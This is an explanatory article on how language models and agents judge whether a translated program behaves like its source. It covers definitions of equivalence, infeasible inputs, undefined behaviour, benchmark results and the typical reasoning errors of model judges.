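# Using LLM agents to judge whether a translated program behaves like its source, and where they fail

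## What a verdict of equivalence claims, and how it can be wrong

Code translation means rewriting software in another programming language while keeping its behaviour the same. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (Rabbi, Saha and Yang, 2026) lists maintaining legacy systems and improving performance among the usual motives. For example, a company might translate a payroll system because few of its engineers still know the language, or a Python service because it would run faster in Rust. Large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code, now do much of this rewriting. Developers increasingly use them to decide whether the new code does what the old code did as well.

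The model judges a translation pair, which consists of a piece of source code, usually one function, and its translation into another language. A function is a named block of code that takes inputs and returns a result, and a large program contains thousands of them.

Judging one function differs from judging a whole program. A programming-contest program reads text and prints text, and the problem statement specifies which inputs are valid. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) built the test set for *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* from such programs. A function inside a larger project has less clearly defined inputs and outputs. It may read or change data that other functions share, and its code may not show which inputs its callers will pass.

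The answer for a single function can also differ from the answer for the whole program. A translated function may mishandle negative numbers while the program behaves exactly as before, because no caller passes a negative number. The program may also fail even though every function returns the right values, because one function no longer writes a file that another reads.

### Functional equivalence

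Call the original P, the translation Q, and the set of permitted inputs D. P and Q are functionally equivalent on D if

**for every x in D: Obs(P, x) = Obs(Q, x)**

where Obs(P, x) is the observable behaviour of P on input x, meaning everything about the run that counts. The value that a function returns nearly always counts. So, usually, do the errors it raises and its side effects, which are the changes it makes outside itself: writing to a file, sending a message over the network, altering a variable that other code reads. Whether the function finishes at all belongs on the list too.

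Before comparing programs in different languages, someone has to define which outcomes in one correspond to which outcomes in the other. For example, a Go function may signal failure by returning an error alongside its result, while the Rust version returns a single value that holds either a result or an error.

A verdict of equivalence depends on D as much as on Obs. Some inputs make the two programs behave differently but cannot occur when people use the software as intended. These infeasible inputs lie outside D, so they do not count against the translation.

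Researchers define D and Obs differently. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of program pairs for testing language models, uses different definitions of equivalence for different types of program. For one group of C programs, the internal states must match at every corresponding point of the run. For programs that run on graphics processors, only the mathematical result has to match, ignoring rounding errors. The same pair could fail the C definition and pass the other, so a verdict of "equivalent" has no fixed meaning until someone has stated D and Obs.

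### An example: characters and bytes

The following Go function counts the characters in a piece of text:

```go
func CountChars(s string) int {
    return len([]rune(s))
}
```

And this is a plausible translation into Rust:

```rust
fn count_chars(s: &str) -> usize {
    s.len()
}
```

Both functions take a string and use `len` to return a length, but the Go function counts code points and the Rust function counts bytes. A code point is the number that Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems, gives to a character. Go calls it a rune, and the Go function converts the string into a list of runes before counting. UTF-8, the usual encoding in both languages, stores each of the 128 ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits, common punctuation) in one byte and every other character in two to four.

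| Input | Go result (runes) | Rust result (bytes) | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 3 | 3 | yes |
| "café" | 4 | 5 | no |
| "hi😊" | 3 | 6 | no |

The letter é takes two bytes and the emoji takes four. If D contains all ordinary text, the pair is not equivalent, because "café" is a counterexample, an input on which the two programs behave differently. If the function receives only product codes made of ASCII letters and digits, the same pair is equivalent.

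This pair passes any test suite with only ASCII inputs, because each ASCII character is exactly one byte and one rune. Measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, does not help either, because the single input "cat" runs every line of both functions and so gives 100% coverage.

*MATCHFIXAGENT* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oxidizer, an existing tool for translating Go into Rust, accepted such a pair because its tests contained only ASCII text. MatchFixAgent, the paper's agent for judging and repairing translations, rejected the pair after trying an emoji, then replaced `.len()` with `.chars().count()`, which counts code points.

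The same paper misdescribes Go's `len()` when discussing a second pair, which computes the edit distance between two strings. Ibrahimzada and colleagues write that `len()` counts Unicode characters, but it does so only for a list of runes. For a string, it returns the number of bytes, as the tutorial Go by Example's *Strings and Runes* shows with a Thai greeting. Rust's `.len()` also counts a string's bytes. The official Rust handbook's chapter *Storing UTF-8 Encoded Text with Strings* gives the length of the twelve-letter Russian greeting "Здравствуйте" as 24. So if the original Go function had been `return len(s)` for a string `s`, the translation `s.len()` would have been right, and a judge who relied on the paper's description would have rejected correct code.

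The edit-distance pair probably comes from go-edlib, a string-comparison library among the projects in the study. Its developer advertises full Unicode compatibility and 100% test coverage on pkg.go.dev (*go edlib@v1.1.0*). If so, the tests ran every line of a library designed to handle Unicode and still didn't catch the difference.

The Go Blog's *Strings, bytes, runes and characters in Go* treats the word "character" as ambiguous. An accented letter can be one code point, or a plain letter followed by a separate code point for the accent. Written the second way, "café" has five code points and six bytes, although a reader sees four letters. The Go function and the repaired Rust function both return 5. Both are arguably wrong, but they are still equivalent, because equivalence means matching the old program's behavior, including its bugs.

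The other detail is that some inputs exist in only one of the languages. A Go string may hold any bytes, including invalid UTF-8, but a Rust string is always valid UTF-8, so the same malformed input can't be passed directly to the Rust function. Whoever judges the pair must either leave such inputs out of D or say how the new program should treat them.

### Why neither tests nor an algorithm can settle every case

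Each test checks the equation above for one value of x. A thousand passing tests establish that the two programs agree on those thousand inputs, and agreement on any other input is an inference. Most functions have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. A function of two 64-bit integers has 2^128 of them, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

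No procedure can read any two programs and always decide correctly whether they are equivalent. Suppose one could. For any program M and input w, let P be a program that ignores its own input, runs M on w, and then returns 0. Let Q be a program that returns 0 at once. P and Q are equivalent exactly when M eventually stops on w, so the procedure could decide whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, including the property of behaving like Q.

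The theorem rules out only a single method that always finishes with the right answer for every pair of programs. Many individual pairs can still be proved equivalent. Li and colleagues, for example, took some of their assembly-language pairs from a tool that formally verifies the programs it produces. A method can also stay reliable by sometimes giving no answer. Language models' mistakes on everyday code have much more ordinary causes than undecidability, such as a wrong assumption about what `len` counts.

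One counterexample is enough to refute equivalence, and anybody can rerun it to check. The exception is an input on which one program never stops, because no amount of waiting proves that the program won't stop. Short of a proof, no comparably small piece of evidence establishes equivalence. This affects even the labels researchers use to grade judges. Sun and colleagues count two contest programs as equivalent if both pass all the test cases for the problem, so their "equivalent" label rests on a finite set of tests.

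### Language models as judges

In the simplest setup, a model receives both programs in one prompt and answers yes or no to whether they are equivalent. It doesn't run either program, so it has to work out from the text what each would do. Sun and colleagues tested nine models this way.

An agent is a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as a file editor, a compiler and a test runner. For the character-counting pair, an agent can search the project for calls to the function, write tests in Go and Rust, run them, and compare the results. Running old and new code on the same inputs and comparing what they do is called differential testing. An agent's advantage over a fixed test suite is that it can choose inputs based on the code. If it finds that the Go version counts runes and the Rust version uses `.len()`, it has a reason to try an emoji, which an old test suite may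 not include. But even if fifty well-chosen tests find no difference, the agent's verdict of equivalence is still an inference from those tests and its reading of the code.

A judge can return a verdict of equivalent, a verdict of not equivalent, or no answer. Ibrahimzada and colleagues record the last as a "validation failure". It happens when a tool crashes, when an agent runs out of time, or when a method depends on existing tests and the project has none for the function. A person then has to check the translation, but hasn't been given a wrong verdict. If the prompt permits only yes or no, the model has to guess when it can't determine whether the programs are equivalent.

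### The two errors and what they cost

A false equivalence is a verdict of "equivalent" on two programs that behave differently. Its effects tend to show up late. Suppose a website uses the Rust function above to limit display names to 20 characters. A name of twelve Russian letters now counts as 24, so the site rejects it. English-speaking testers see nothing wrong, and by the time someone complains, the team may have retired the Go version that showed the right behaviour.

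In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025), an agent judged whether the programs in each of fifteen pairs were equivalent. It called nine pairs equivalent and was wrong about six of those, but all six of its "not equivalent" verdicts were right. In one of the failures, the agent wrongly assumed that two checks, `has_value` and `!IsEmpty`, meant the same thing. Fifteen pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a judge's "not equivalent" verdicts can be much more reliable than its "equivalent" ones.

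A false inequivalence is a verdict of "not equivalent" on a pair that behaves the same in every respect that matters. The harm is immediate and mostly wasted labour. An engineer looks for a bug that isn't there, or an automatic repair step rewrites working code and may break it. After enough false alarms, reviewers start to dismiss correct reports of inequivalence too.

This error often comes from how the translated program is built or tested rather than from its logic. Rabbi and colleagues examined failed translations from a set of 6,164 and found that some were correct. Some C programs had failed because the build command lacked the flag that links the math library, and some Python programs because they had to meet a time limit meant for fast C++ code. Automated scripts made those rejections without a model as judge, but an agent that compiles and runs code can run into the same problems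 and wrongly conclude that the translation is at fault.

How much either error matters also depends on how many of the translations are faulty. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of faulty pairs and rejects 10% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 pairs are faulty, it accepts 830 pairs, 20 of them faulty, so about 2% of its "equivalent" verdicts are wrong. It rejects 170 pairs, 90 of them sound, so more than half of its "not equivalent" verdicts are wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 pairs are faulty, the same judge accepts 550 pairs, 100 of them faulty, so about 18% of its "equivalent" verdicts are wrong.

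A single accuracy figure hides all this. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small and now old model, correctly labelled every equivalent pair of Python programs but only 2% of the non-equivalent ones. Labelling nearly every pair equivalent gives an accuracy of about 50% on a test set split evenly between the two kinds.

"False positive" can mean either kind of wrong verdict, depending on which answer counts as positive. Sun and colleagues, Ibrahimzada and colleagues and *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* all use it for a false equivalence, because "equivalent" is their positive answer. Rabbi and colleagues likewise call a wrongly rejected translation a "false negative". People who work with bug-finding tools commonly count a reported bug as the positive, so their false positive is a false alarm, which in judging translations would be a false inequivalence.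 Before comparing two false-positive rates, a reader has to check which answer each paper counts as positive.

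## Deciding which differences count

As with the character-counting pair, the verdict on a translation can depend entirely on which inputs D contains. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, describe a C function that stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer. For a string of 2^32 + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, so the function processes three characters and continues. The Rust translation stores the same truncated length but then goes through the whole string, runs past the end of an array and panics (stops with an error).

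The translation is wrong if D includes strings of more than four gigabytes, but right if the function only ever receives postcodes. Kim and colleagues count the case as a genuine bug because their tool, R2C2, allows every input the machine could hold unless the user restricts the inputs, for example to positive integers or non-empty lists.

### Which inputs the judge may use

A judge that tries inputs outside D reports equivalent programs as inequivalent. Kim and colleagues ran an older tool, VERT, on the translations they had tested with R2C2. VERT reported counterexamples for 120 that R2C2 had proved correct, and none was genuine. For 65 of them, VERT had supplied invalid inputs, such as an array with a length that didn't match it. C functions often take an array and its length as separate arguments, and the function's signature doesn't specify that the two must match.

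Agents make this mistake too. Ibrahimzada and colleagues tested MatchFixAgent on several projects, including textrank, a Go library that picks out the key words and sentences in a text. One of its functions inserts a value into a map, a table that pairs keys with values. MatchFixAgent started with a map that held only the text "SomeString" under the key 1. The Go function returned 0, its Rust translation returned 1, and the agent judged them "not equivalent".

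The two functions differ on that input, but textrank's public interface, the functions that outside code is meant to call, never produces a map in that state. The input is therefore infeasible, and Ibrahimzada and colleagues count the verdict as wrong. It is one of seven wrong verdicts with this cause. Such inputs often come from tests that set private fields directly or call private helper functions in ways the project never does.

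In a strict setting, D contains everything the types allow, so the judge doesn't have to trace every caller. This also protects against later changes, since a new function might put the map into the state that is currently impossible. The loose setting covers only what users of the current software can experience. For most migrations the loose setting seems right, as long as the judge still reports the infeasible counterexample as a note.

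### Errors and crashes

One part of MatchFixAgent is instructed to check that the two functions have equivalent error types, messages and recovery. It would flag a translation that raises a general `IOException` where the original raised `FileNotFoundError`. That strictness makes sense if the calling code creates a missing file but treats every other error as fatal, because it can't tell from the general error whether the file is missing. The wording of a message that only people read in a log matters much less, and requiring identical text would reject many translations that use the new language's standard library.

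Command-line programs need a stricter rule, because scripts may read their messages and exit codes. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built for TRACTOR, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to translate C into Rust. The benchmark requires the translated program to produce the same standard output, standard error and exit code as the source. Test writers can specify a text pattern instead of an exact message.

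Differences in crash behavior are harder to judge. When memory runs out, C's `calloc` returns a null pointer, which the caller can handle, while Rust's `vec!` panics. Kim and colleagues classify two translations with this difference as incorrect, but add that some people may want to accept them, since `vec!` is the usual way to allocate memory in Rust and allocation rarely fails.

*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) compares two translation tools whose output handles failed allocation differently. TranslationGym's output panics, while C2SaferRust's returns a null pointer, which is less natural in Rust but lets the calling code handle the failure. The panic matters little in a program that would have quit anyway, but in a server it could end a process that the C version would have kept running.

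### Integer overflow and undefined behaviour

The C standard leaves some operations undefined, so a program that performs one may do anything. Examples include reading past the end of an array and signed overflow, such as adding 1 to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer. In Rust, the same addition panics in a debug build, the kind programmers use during development, and by default wraps to −2,147,483,648 in a release build. A definition of equivalence therefore has to specify which build the judge should test.

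Kim and colleagues use a loose rule called refinement: everything the Rust program can do must be something the C program could also have done. Where C is undefined, any Rust behaviour passes. Okhravi and colleagues take the compiled C program as the reference, even when its output results from undefined behaviour. Suppose a C function returns `x + 1`, and the compiled version wraps around, as it usually does. For x = 2,147,483,647, the two rules give these verdicts:

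| Rust translation | Result | The C standard decides | The compiled C program decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x + 1`, debug build | panic | accept | reject |
| `x + 1`, release build | −2,147,483,648 | accept | accept |
| `x.wrapping_add(1)` | −2,147,483,648 | accept | accept |
| `x.saturating_add(1)` | 2,147,483,647 | accept | reject |

The stricter rule protects people who rely on what the old program did. *WFDB-x* (Sameni, 2026) describes a C package for heart recordings and other physiological signals. The package adds up the samples, lets the sum overflow, and stores the result as a 16-bit checksum. Later implementations handled the overflow differently, so the same recording can receive different checksums depending on the software that wrote the file.

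However, undefined behaviour is often a security hole, and closing such holes is a main reason for moving to Rust. A rule that requires the old output can penalise a translation for closing one. But the loose rule also accepts the last row of the table, where the translation silently returns a different number. Okhravi and colleagues consider a silent change the worst outcome. They leave open whether preserving the old behaviour or adding error handling is better, and for now their automated scoring skips tests known to trigger undefined behaviour.

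Even a tool designed around the loose rule can misapply it. R2C2 produced 26 counterexamples of its own, but 23 were false alarms, 20 from signed overflow and three from reading beyond a row of a two-dimensional array. R2C2 compares compiled code, in which the compiler has given the undefined operation a definite result. An agent that runs the C program has the same problem, because the output doesn't show whether the C standard guarantees it. Compiling the C code with a sanitizer, which reports many undefined operations as they happen, would help.

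### Speed

In MatchFixAgent's instructions, equivalence includes similar "performance-critical complexity", whereas Okhravi and colleagues measure running time and memory separately from correctness. Speed can also become part of a definition without anyone noticing. In PolyHuman, Sun and colleagues' set of contest programs, a program that exceeds the time limit counts as incorrect, so a pair can be labeled "not equivalent" only because one program is slow. But in their error analysis, they prompt the model to consider only input and output, so a model that follows the prompt would be marked wrong on such a pair.

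Some difference in speed is normal when the language changes, and a judge that rejected every slower program would reject most translations from C++ into Python. But a translation that replaces a fast lookup with a search through a long list can return the right values and still make a nightly job run into the morning. A workable compromise is for the judge to ignore slowdowns by a constant factor and report any translation whose running time grows faster with input size than the source's.

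### Restructuring to suit the new language

A good Rust programmer would often organise the code differently from the C original. Okhravi and colleagues allow this for complete programs, where only the outward behaviour must match. Libraries must keep their function names and signatures so that existing C code can still call them.

MatchFixAgent rejected a Rust translation of a function from deltachat-core, the C library behind the messaging app Delta Chat. The function retrieves a field called `blobdir`. The agent objected that the Rust version doesn't check for a null pointer and that it returns a reference to the field, where the C version returns a copy. Both differences are real, but Rust's type system guarantees that `blobdir` is never null, and the reference is read-only, so the caller can't change the original through it. Ibrahimzada and colleagues conclude that a developer wouldn't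 care about either difference, and they attribute the wrong verdict to an overly strict definition of equivalence.

The researchers chose that definition themselves. The agent's prompt requires "identical program states at all corresponding points", and a copy and a reference are different states, so the agent arguably applied its instructions correctly. Its objection would also matter if C code still called the function. A C caller would normally free the copy after use, and doing the same with a reference could free memory that the library still needs and crash the program.

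Deltachat-core belongs to RustRepoTrans, a benchmark of human-written Rust translations. Some of these translations depart so far from the original structure that a correctly translated function isn't equivalent to its source function. Ibrahimzada and colleagues excluded 11 disagreements for this reason. In such a project, a judge that compares one function at a time may not be able to tell whether the translation is correct.

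### Build commands and time limits

The commands that build and run a program can also impose requirements that nobody chose. Rabbi and colleagues found correct translations that had failed for this reason. Their programs came from the Avatar, CodeNet and EvalPlus benchmarks and covered C, C++, Java, Python and Go. They used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder, which are now old models. About 600 of GPT-4o's translations, roughly one in ten, failed at first, and the researchers inspected 150 of those by hand. They blamed the set-up if changing only the set-up made the translated program compile and pass.

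Many C programs failed because the scripts compiled them with a minimal command such as `gcc file.c -o file`, which leaves out the flags needed to link outside libraries. The missing flags included `-lm` for maths, `-lgmp` for very large numbers, and `-lssl` and `-lcrypto` for cryptography. Correct Java translations, like the Python ones, failed because the time limits were carried over from the source language.

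Rabbi and colleagues call the number of false failures significant but don't say how many came from flags, linker commands or time limits. They do give a rate for a related problem, errors in the tests themselves, which made correct translations fail. A model converting EvalPlus's Python tests into Java made errors in about 5–10% of the 164 cases. Telling the model which data types to use cut this to below 1%.

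Unlike a fixed script, an agent can read the linker's error message, add the missing flag and try again. If the program still doesn't build and the agent can't tell whether the code or the setup is at fault, it should give no answer.

### When the label is wrong

An unclear definition also distorts the scores researchers give judges. Sun and colleagues examined 81 pairs on which OpenAI's o4-mini had repeatedly disagreed with PolyHuman's labels. In 17 of them, the model had correctly answered "not equivalent" where the label was "equivalent".

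In 13 of the 17, the contest problem had more than one valid answer. If a problem asks for any shortest route through a maze, for example, two programs can print different routes and both pass. They are equivalent if Obs means "solves the problem", but not under the prompt's definition, which required the same output for every possible input. In the other four, the model had found a genuine counterexample that the contest's tests had missed.

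The label was wrong in 35 of the 81 cases, nearly half, where the model answered "not equivalent" and the label was "equivalent". This share is not a reliable estimate of the label error rate across PolyHuman, because Sun and colleagues examined only pairs on which the model and the label disagreed.

### Writing the definition down

A written definition can also say which old bugs the translation should fix. Sameni used AI to port the heart-recording package to seven languages. Each tool had to reproduce the original's output, messages, exit statuses and files "except for documented deviations". For example, the C package assumes 250 samples per second when a recording doesn't state its rate, and it can silently lose annotations that arrive out of order. The new versions correct both faults by default, and a legacy mode keeps the old behaviour. Sameni tested the two modes separately so that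 a deliberate correction couldn't be mistaken for a translation error, or the reverse.

Instructions to a model can be concrete about which behavior must stay the same. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a system for translating small Linux kernel programs from C to Rust. Its repair prompt requires the model to preserve every observable effect and to match integer widths and return codes.

For a C command-line program that a team is rewriting entirely in Rust, the judge's instructions might read:

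The LLM judge should count differences only on inputs that the function can receive when people use the program as documented, and report differences on other inputs separately. Return values, printed results, written files and exit statuses must match, but if the documentation allows several correct results, the judge should accept any of them. Both versions must report errors on the same inputs, and error types must match where calling code tells them apart. The wording of error messages matters only if a script reads them. A panic doesn't match a returned error, except when memory runs out. The judge should test the release build. Where the C standard leaves the behaviour undefined, it should accept the compiled C program's result or a panic, and list the case for a person to review. It should ignore internal structure and constant-factor differences in speed, but report any case where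 running time grows faster with input size than it does in the source program. It should also accept the intentional changes listed in the project's file of deviations. If the code doesn't build or a test runs out of time, the judge should check the set-up first, and give no answer if it can't find the cause.

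## Judging by reading the two programs

Once someone has decided which differences count, the simplest judge is a model that reads both programs, without running either, and gives a yes or no verdict on whether they behave the same. This method works even on code that no longer builds, and a verdict takes seconds.

Researchers test this method on pairs of programs that they already know behave the same or differently. Most of these pairs are in a single language, and none consists of a program and its translation, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well a model would judge a real migration.

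### Pairs made by compilers

Wei and colleagues generated EquiBench's 2,400 program pairs automatically. Each of its six categories has 200 equivalent and 200 non-equivalent pairs. For the C programs, they used compiler techniques to find code that has no effect, then created equivalent pairs by deleting such code and non-equivalent pairs by deleting code that does have an effect.

| Language | How two equivalent programs differ | Average of 19 models | Best model |
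|---|---|---|---|
| C | one lacks code that has no effect | 49.0% | 76.2% |
| CUDA (for graphics processors) | a compiler organised the same calculation in two ways | 53.4% | 63.8% |
| x86-64 assembly | one is an optimised rewrite of the other | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Python | different algorithms | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| Python | different variable names | 78.1% | 96.5% |
| Python | different algorithms and variable names | 68.5% | 88.5% |

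OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, had the best overall score, 82.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the C pairs, the average score was slightly below chance, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 38.5% right. Those programs are hard to read because a tool generated them at random and they average 541 lines.

On the CUDA pairs, the models leaned strongly towards answering "not equivalent", which the overall scores don't show. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, while GPT-4o recognised 99% of the non-equivalent pairs and none of the equivalent ones. The way Wei and colleagues built the pairs probably explains part of this. Programs in the equivalent pairs look different because the compiler reorganised them so thoroughly, and those in the non-equivalent pairs look different because they came from different calculations. A model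 that rejects every pair that looks different therefore gets half the answers right.

The same reliance on appearance can also lead a model to judge different programs equivalent. o3-mini correctly judged two CUDA programs that multiply a matrix by a vector to be equivalent. In the second program, many threads load data into shared memory, and two synchronisation calls make them wait for each other. When Wei and colleagues deleted the first call, a thread could read data before another had written it, but o3-mini still answered "equivalent". It gave the same answer when they deleted only the second call. It rejected both altered versions, and explained the fault correctly, only after a hint about the missing synchronisation.

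### Small edits that break a program

Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, introduced CETBench, which contains many pairs of programs that look almost the same but are not equivalent. They began with pairs of Python programs from coding contests. A pair could be two copies of one program, two different correct solutions to a problem, a correct and an incorrect solution, or solutions to two different problems. They then applied one to five random edits, drawn from seven types.

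Each type of edit has a harmless version and a breaking version. For example, the harmless version of one edit reverses the condition of an `if` statement and swaps its two branches, while the breaking version reverses only the condition. Another edit renames a variable everywhere it is used, and its breaking version misses one use. Oza and colleagues ran the contest's tests on every edited program and kept a breaking edit only if at least one test failed.

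Before any edits, every model recognised at least 99% of the identical copies. This table gives the share of correct verdicts on the copies after editing, and on different correct solutions without any edits:

| Model | Copies, harmless edits | Copies, breaking edits | Different correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 98.0% | 0.2% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.0% | 30.5% | 79.7% |
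| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5% | 90.5% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% | 53.8% |

The two small models missed most of the breaking edits. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, caught 93% of them, but it also rejected nearly half the pairs of correct solutions. One reason may be that Oza and colleagues left the problem description out of the prompt, so the permitted inputs weren't specified. For example, two solutions might agree on every positive number but differ on zero, which the contest never uses. Without the problem description, it would be reasonable to reject that pair.

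The models also rejected some pairs correctly but for the wrong reasons. Oza and colleagues read the models' explanations for different solutions with breaking edits and often found that the model had cited the difference in algorithm and missed the edit. An engineer who followed such an explanation would look for the bug in the wrong place. GPT-5.1 rejected 92.6% of these pairs after the edits, but it had already rejected 49.6% of them before the edits, when they were equivalent.

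Asking models to reason before answering didn't reliably help. It lowered GPT-4o's score on copies with breaking edits from 81.0% to 65.5%, and its overall score on EquiBench from 65.0% to 62.5%. Training worked better. When Oza and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a mixture of edited and unedited pairs, the share of breaking edits it caught rose from 0.2% to 77.0%, though it also rejected more of the harmless ones. It isn't clear whether this would carry over to kinds of edit that weren't in the training data.

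Oza and colleagues also paired Java programs with Python ones. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the pairs of different correct solutions, down from 73% when both programs were in Python. It rejected 76% of the pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, up from 67%. So the change of language made it more inclined to answer "not equivalent", whether or not that was right.

### Contest programs in three languages

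PolyHuman, which Sun and colleagues published in August 2026, is closer to the task of judging translations because most of its pairs contain programs in two different languages. They took the programs from CodeContests, a public collection of contest problems with correct and incorrect solutions by human programmers. For each problem, in each of C++, Java and Python, they randomly chose two programs that passed all the tests and one that failed.

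Sun and colleagues made 15 pairs from each problem's nine programs. A pair counts as equivalent if both programs pass, and as non-equivalent if one passes and the other fails. Six pairs are within one language (three equivalent, three not), and nine are across languages (three equivalent, six not). They used 500 of PolyHuman's 5,035 problems, which gave 7,500 pairs.

All nine models received the same kind of prompt. It contained the problem description and the two programs, told the model to reason about behaviour instead of superficial similarity, and allowed only yes or no. The ranges below cover the different languages and language pairs:

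| Model | Same language, equivalent | Same language, non-equivalent | Across languages, equivalent | Across languages, non-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80–84% | 83–93% | 81–85% | 87–93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59–66% | 91–94% | 62–64% | 86–92% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 50–60% | 65–71% | 53–62% | 55–63% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66–75% | 40–54% | 63–80% | 30–48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44–78% | 28–66% | 51–72% | 31–56% |
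| CodeLlama-13B | 30–53% | 52–76% | 22–48% | 59–81% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 96–99% | 1–6% | 97–99% | 1–5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 4–7% | 99–100% | 2–3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2–3% | 100% | 1–2% |

o4-mini was clearly the best. It wrongly rejected 15–20% of the equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted 7–17% of the others, and crossing languages made little difference. The other models are small, and all except GPT-OSS-20B date from 2023 or 2024, so few people would choose them for this job today.

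Human-written programs are harder to judge than artificial pairs. The model o4-mini averaged 87% on the Python pairs, but 97% on a sample from SeqCoBench, a benchmark made by applying small edits to Python programs (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2025, *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*). Programs in that sample average eight lines, so length may explain some of the gap.

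Scores also vary between studies of the same model. Sun and colleagues measured 82% for o4-mini on EquiBench's Python pairs with different algorithms, while Wei and colleagues measured 89%. The two studies used different prompts, and o4-mini's answers vary from run to run. A difference of a few points between two papers therefore doesn't establish that one model is a better judge than another.

### How a one-sided judge gets a respectable score

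Mistral-7B accepts nearly every pair as equivalent. For example, if it accepted all 200 equivalent pairs and 196 of the 200 non-equivalent pairs in a balanced set, it would get 204 of 400 answers right. That is 51%, the score Sun and colleagues measured for it on EquiBench's Python pairs. A model that guessed at random would score about the same but would accept only about half the pairs.

Accuracy also depends on the proportion of pairs that are equivalent. In PolyHuman, nine of every 15 pairs are non-equivalent, so Mistral-7B gets about 41% right overall. If 900 of a team's 1,000 translations were correct, a judge that accepted all 900 and caught 2% of the faulty ones, or two out of 100, would get 902 verdicts right, an accuracy of 90%.

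Other models have the opposite bias. CodeLlama-13B rejected 78% of the equivalent pairs of Python and C++ programs, while the smaller CodeLlama-7B accepted 98% of them. A team therefore has to measure the bias of the specific model it plans to use. Sun and colleagues suggest combining models with opposite biases. That could help if each model can still distinguish equivalent pairs from non-equivalent ones, but a model that accepts 98% of all pairs adds almost no information to a vote.

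### Difficulty, similarity and repeated runs

CodeContests grades its problems from A (easy) to G (expert), and o4-mini was worse at telling equivalent pairs from non-equivalent ones on the harder problems. It judged 83.0% of equivalent pairs to be equivalent on the easiest problems, but only 54.2% on the hardest. The share of non-equivalent pairs it accepted as equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%, so it wasn't simply being more cautious. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, its accuracy would fall from about 89% to 60%.

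o4-mini was also more likely to accept pairs of programs that looked alike, even after Sun and colleagues accounted for difficulty, length, language and the correct answer. They measured similarity with CodeBLEU, which compares both wording and structure. The effect was much smaller than that of the correct answer, so the model wasn't just matching text. Wei and colleagues measured similarity with a plagiarism detector and found the same tendency on EquiBench, where accuracy rose with similarity on equivalent pairs and fell on non-equivalent ones. This is a problem for judging translations because a faulty translation often follows its source line by line, so it looks much like a correct one.

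To see how stable the verdicts were, Sun and colleagues ran o4-mini three times on each of 900 pairs, with identical settings. The answers changed on 162 pairs, or 18%. They had set the other models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero, but o4-mini doesn't offer that setting.

A team could run the judge three times and treat any disagreement as no answer, which would expose unstable verdicts but not consistent mistakes. On 81 of the 900 pairs, o4-mini contradicted the label in at least two of the three runs. It accepted 46 pairs labelled non-equivalent and rejected 35 labelled equivalent. But 17 of those 35 labels were wrong, which leaves 18 apparent false inequivalences against 46 false equivalences. Some of o4-mini's apparent caution in the table above may therefore also come from wrong labels.

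### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Sun and colleagues then asked o4-mini to explain its verdicts on the 81 pairs step by step, which corrected nine of them. They set aside 17 pairs with disputed labels and sorted the remaining 55 mistakes by cause. Someone else might sort them differently, but the counts give a fair idea of what went wrong.

The largest group, 21 mistakes, came from overlooked details such as an index, a loop condition or a variable that changes during the run. In one case, both programs looked for prime numbers that divide the input values. The model recognised this shared purpose and accepted the pair. It missed that only one of the programs removed each factor from the number after finding it. These simplified functions have the same kind of difference:

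```python
def factors_a(x):
    found = set()
    d = 2
    while d * d <= x:
        if x % d == 0:
            found.add(d)
        d += 1
    return found

def factors_b(x):
    found = set()
    d = 2
    while d * d <= x:
        while x % d == 0:
            found.add(d)
            x //= d
        d += 1
    if x > 1:
        found.add(x)
    return found
```

For 12, both functions return 2 and 3. For 14, the first function finds 2 and stops before reaching 7, because 4 × 4 is more than 14. The second function also finds 2, but divides 14 by it and adds the resulting 7 at the end. A reader who recognises that both programs find prime factors, but doesn't follow `x` through the loop, will miss this difference.

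In another 11 mistakes, the model recognised a similar approach in both programs and reached a conclusion without comparing what they do. In one such pair, the first program chose numbers from a priority queue and the second filled gaps from a set. The model described both as the same greedy method, one that makes the best available choice at each step, and didn't check whether they gave the same output. In six more cases, the model compared the programs' behaviour but misunderstood the property that decided the answer.

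The remaining 17 mistakes came from missing or misapplied knowledge. Eleven involved a language feature or built-in function. For example, one program called `binarySearch` on an array that could contain repeated values. The function may return the position of any matching value, but the model assumed it would return a particular one. Five involved mathematics or algorithms, and in the last one the model misunderstood what "equivalent" meant.

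### Newer models

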